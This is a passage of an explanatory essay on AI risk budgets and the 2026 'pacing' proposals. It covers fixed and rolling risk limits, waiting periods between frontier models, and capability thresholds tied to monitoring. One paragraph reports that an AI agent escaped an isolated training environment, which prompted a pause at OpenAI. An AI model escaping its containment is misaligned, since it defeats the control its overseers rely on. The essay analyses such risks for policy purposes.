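Corrected estimates cause more trouble. Suppose the regulator learns in year six that the true risk so far was 0.6%. On a strict reading, the society has used six times its budget and can never take another risk. That would punish people for an error they can't undo, so it would be more sensible to set a new budget for the remaining years. The regulator should still publish the 0.6% figure so that people can judge how far to trust the next estimates.

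### Fixed and rolling budgets

A fixed budget sets one total for a whole period. The advantage is that nobody is allowed more risk just because they have survived so far, but the total also can't change as people learn more about the benefits. If the 0.1% has been used up by year eight and a developer has a model that could help end a pandemic, a strict regulator would have to refuse it.

A fixed period also rewards developers for delaying releases. A model that adds a risk of 10 in a million every year uses 100 in a million of the budget if it comes out at the start of the decade, but only 20 in a million if it comes out two years before the end. Counting all of a model's future risk against the budget when it comes out removes that advantage.

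A rolling budget applies the 0.1% limit to every ten-year window, so risk taken in year one stops counting in year eleven. This is stricter than granting a new 0.1% at the start of each decade, which would let developers use 0.1% in the last month of one decade and another 0.1% in the first month of the next. But a rolling budget still allows a total risk of about 1% over a century and about 9.5% over a thousand years.

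A compromise would be to review the limit every ten years but require it to fall each time. If it halved each decade, from 0.1% to 0.05% and so on, the total across all decades would never exceed 0.2%. Legislators could make increases harder to pass than cuts, and could delay when an increase takes effect so that no company could obtain one just to get a model it had already built approved.

### Running out

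If the budget ran out, the regulator would have to refuse new releases and make developers withdraw closed models, delete the weights and stop risky internal work. Some risk would still remain, because nobody can recall public models. If those models add 0.002% risk a year and the decade has three years left, the regulator must stop approving releases while 0.006% is still unused to stay within the budget.

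A government seems unlikely to enforce this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that about 40% of the US stock market was tied to AI, and that American companies and officials feared losing the lead to China if they slowed down alone. The society would also have to give up a hugely profitable technology because of a calculation, when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

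Limits of this kind have a mixed record. The US Congress has raised or changed the limit on federal debt dozens of times since 1960, usually when the government was about to reach it. Fishing authorities do close fisheries once boats have caught the year's quota, but the boats can go out again next season. People may be more willing to obey a small yearly limit than one that rules out new models for several years.

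AI companies have paused for short periods. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from an isolated training environment. OpenAI also says it will slow or stop when going ahead would create an "unacceptable safety risk". But OpenAI itself decides which risks are unacceptable, and a pause is easier to justify after an alarming incident than when a budget requires it.

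Little may change when a company reaches a limit, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. The threshold is met when progress is about twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. On 6 November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's study of the company that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic said the same within days, but its policy did not require it to stop.

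### The 2026 pacing proposals

In 2026 people inside the AI companies began to propose ways of slowing down, which they called "pacing". In July, employees addressed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to the US government. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that it had 1,224 signatures within about a day, including those of almost 10% of Anthropic's staff and about 3% of OpenAI's, and that both companies endorsed it.

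The letter called for developing the tools to slow down, because society "may need the option to buy time", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That makes sense even to someone who thinks a slowdown is premature, since a risk budget is useless if nobody can stop when it runs out. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, called the wording too soft. Soares said experts' estimates of the chance that AI will destroy civilisation range from 2% to over 90%, and that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed like this about it.

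Amodei's September essay went further and called for a slower pace. Its three steps were outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. According to Parekh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported it within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, and Washington called it a hoax.

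The November essay proposed laws, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

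Lifland used the same group's model to estimate delays to earlier milestones. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic postponing its next training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These estimates are very uncertain, and they don't confirm each other because they come from the same model.

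These delays are all much shorter than Amodei's extra year or two. If the one-time risk of a transition halves with every two years of research, as in the earlier example, a 126-day delay cuts it by about 11% and a 37-day delay by about 3%.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. If it takes six more generations of models to reach the point of no return, a 14-day delay for each adds up to 84 days. Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, and thinks the company should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

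The 14-day wait may be more useful than its length suggests. Parekh notes that Anthropic's safety and security teams may use a new model during that time, which gives them a head start on the people improving capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Amodei has said Anthropic may lengthen the period. Lifland also values the wait as practice, since a company that has never waited two weeks is unlikely to manage a year.

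On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

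A safety threshold ties the schedule to preparation instead of the calendar, which suits one-time risks. If safety research takes five years longer than expected, a threshold makes developers wait, while a 60-day rule lets them proceed after 60 days even if the research isn't finished. But someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Amodei's plan to block models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety also depends on that judgment. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because regulators can measure that without deciding how dangerous a model is.

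OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, the same as if there were eight equally likely options. Several companies could report the score for the same text, which would make their models easy to compare. But perplexity doesn't measure danger directly. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they follow instructions, and better tools could make a model more dangerous without changing its score.

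Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The plan also sets no limit on total risk. If developers passed ten thresholds over the decade, and the safeguards at each left a 0.02% risk that everyone considered acceptable, the society would have accepted a total risk of 0.2%, twice its budget.
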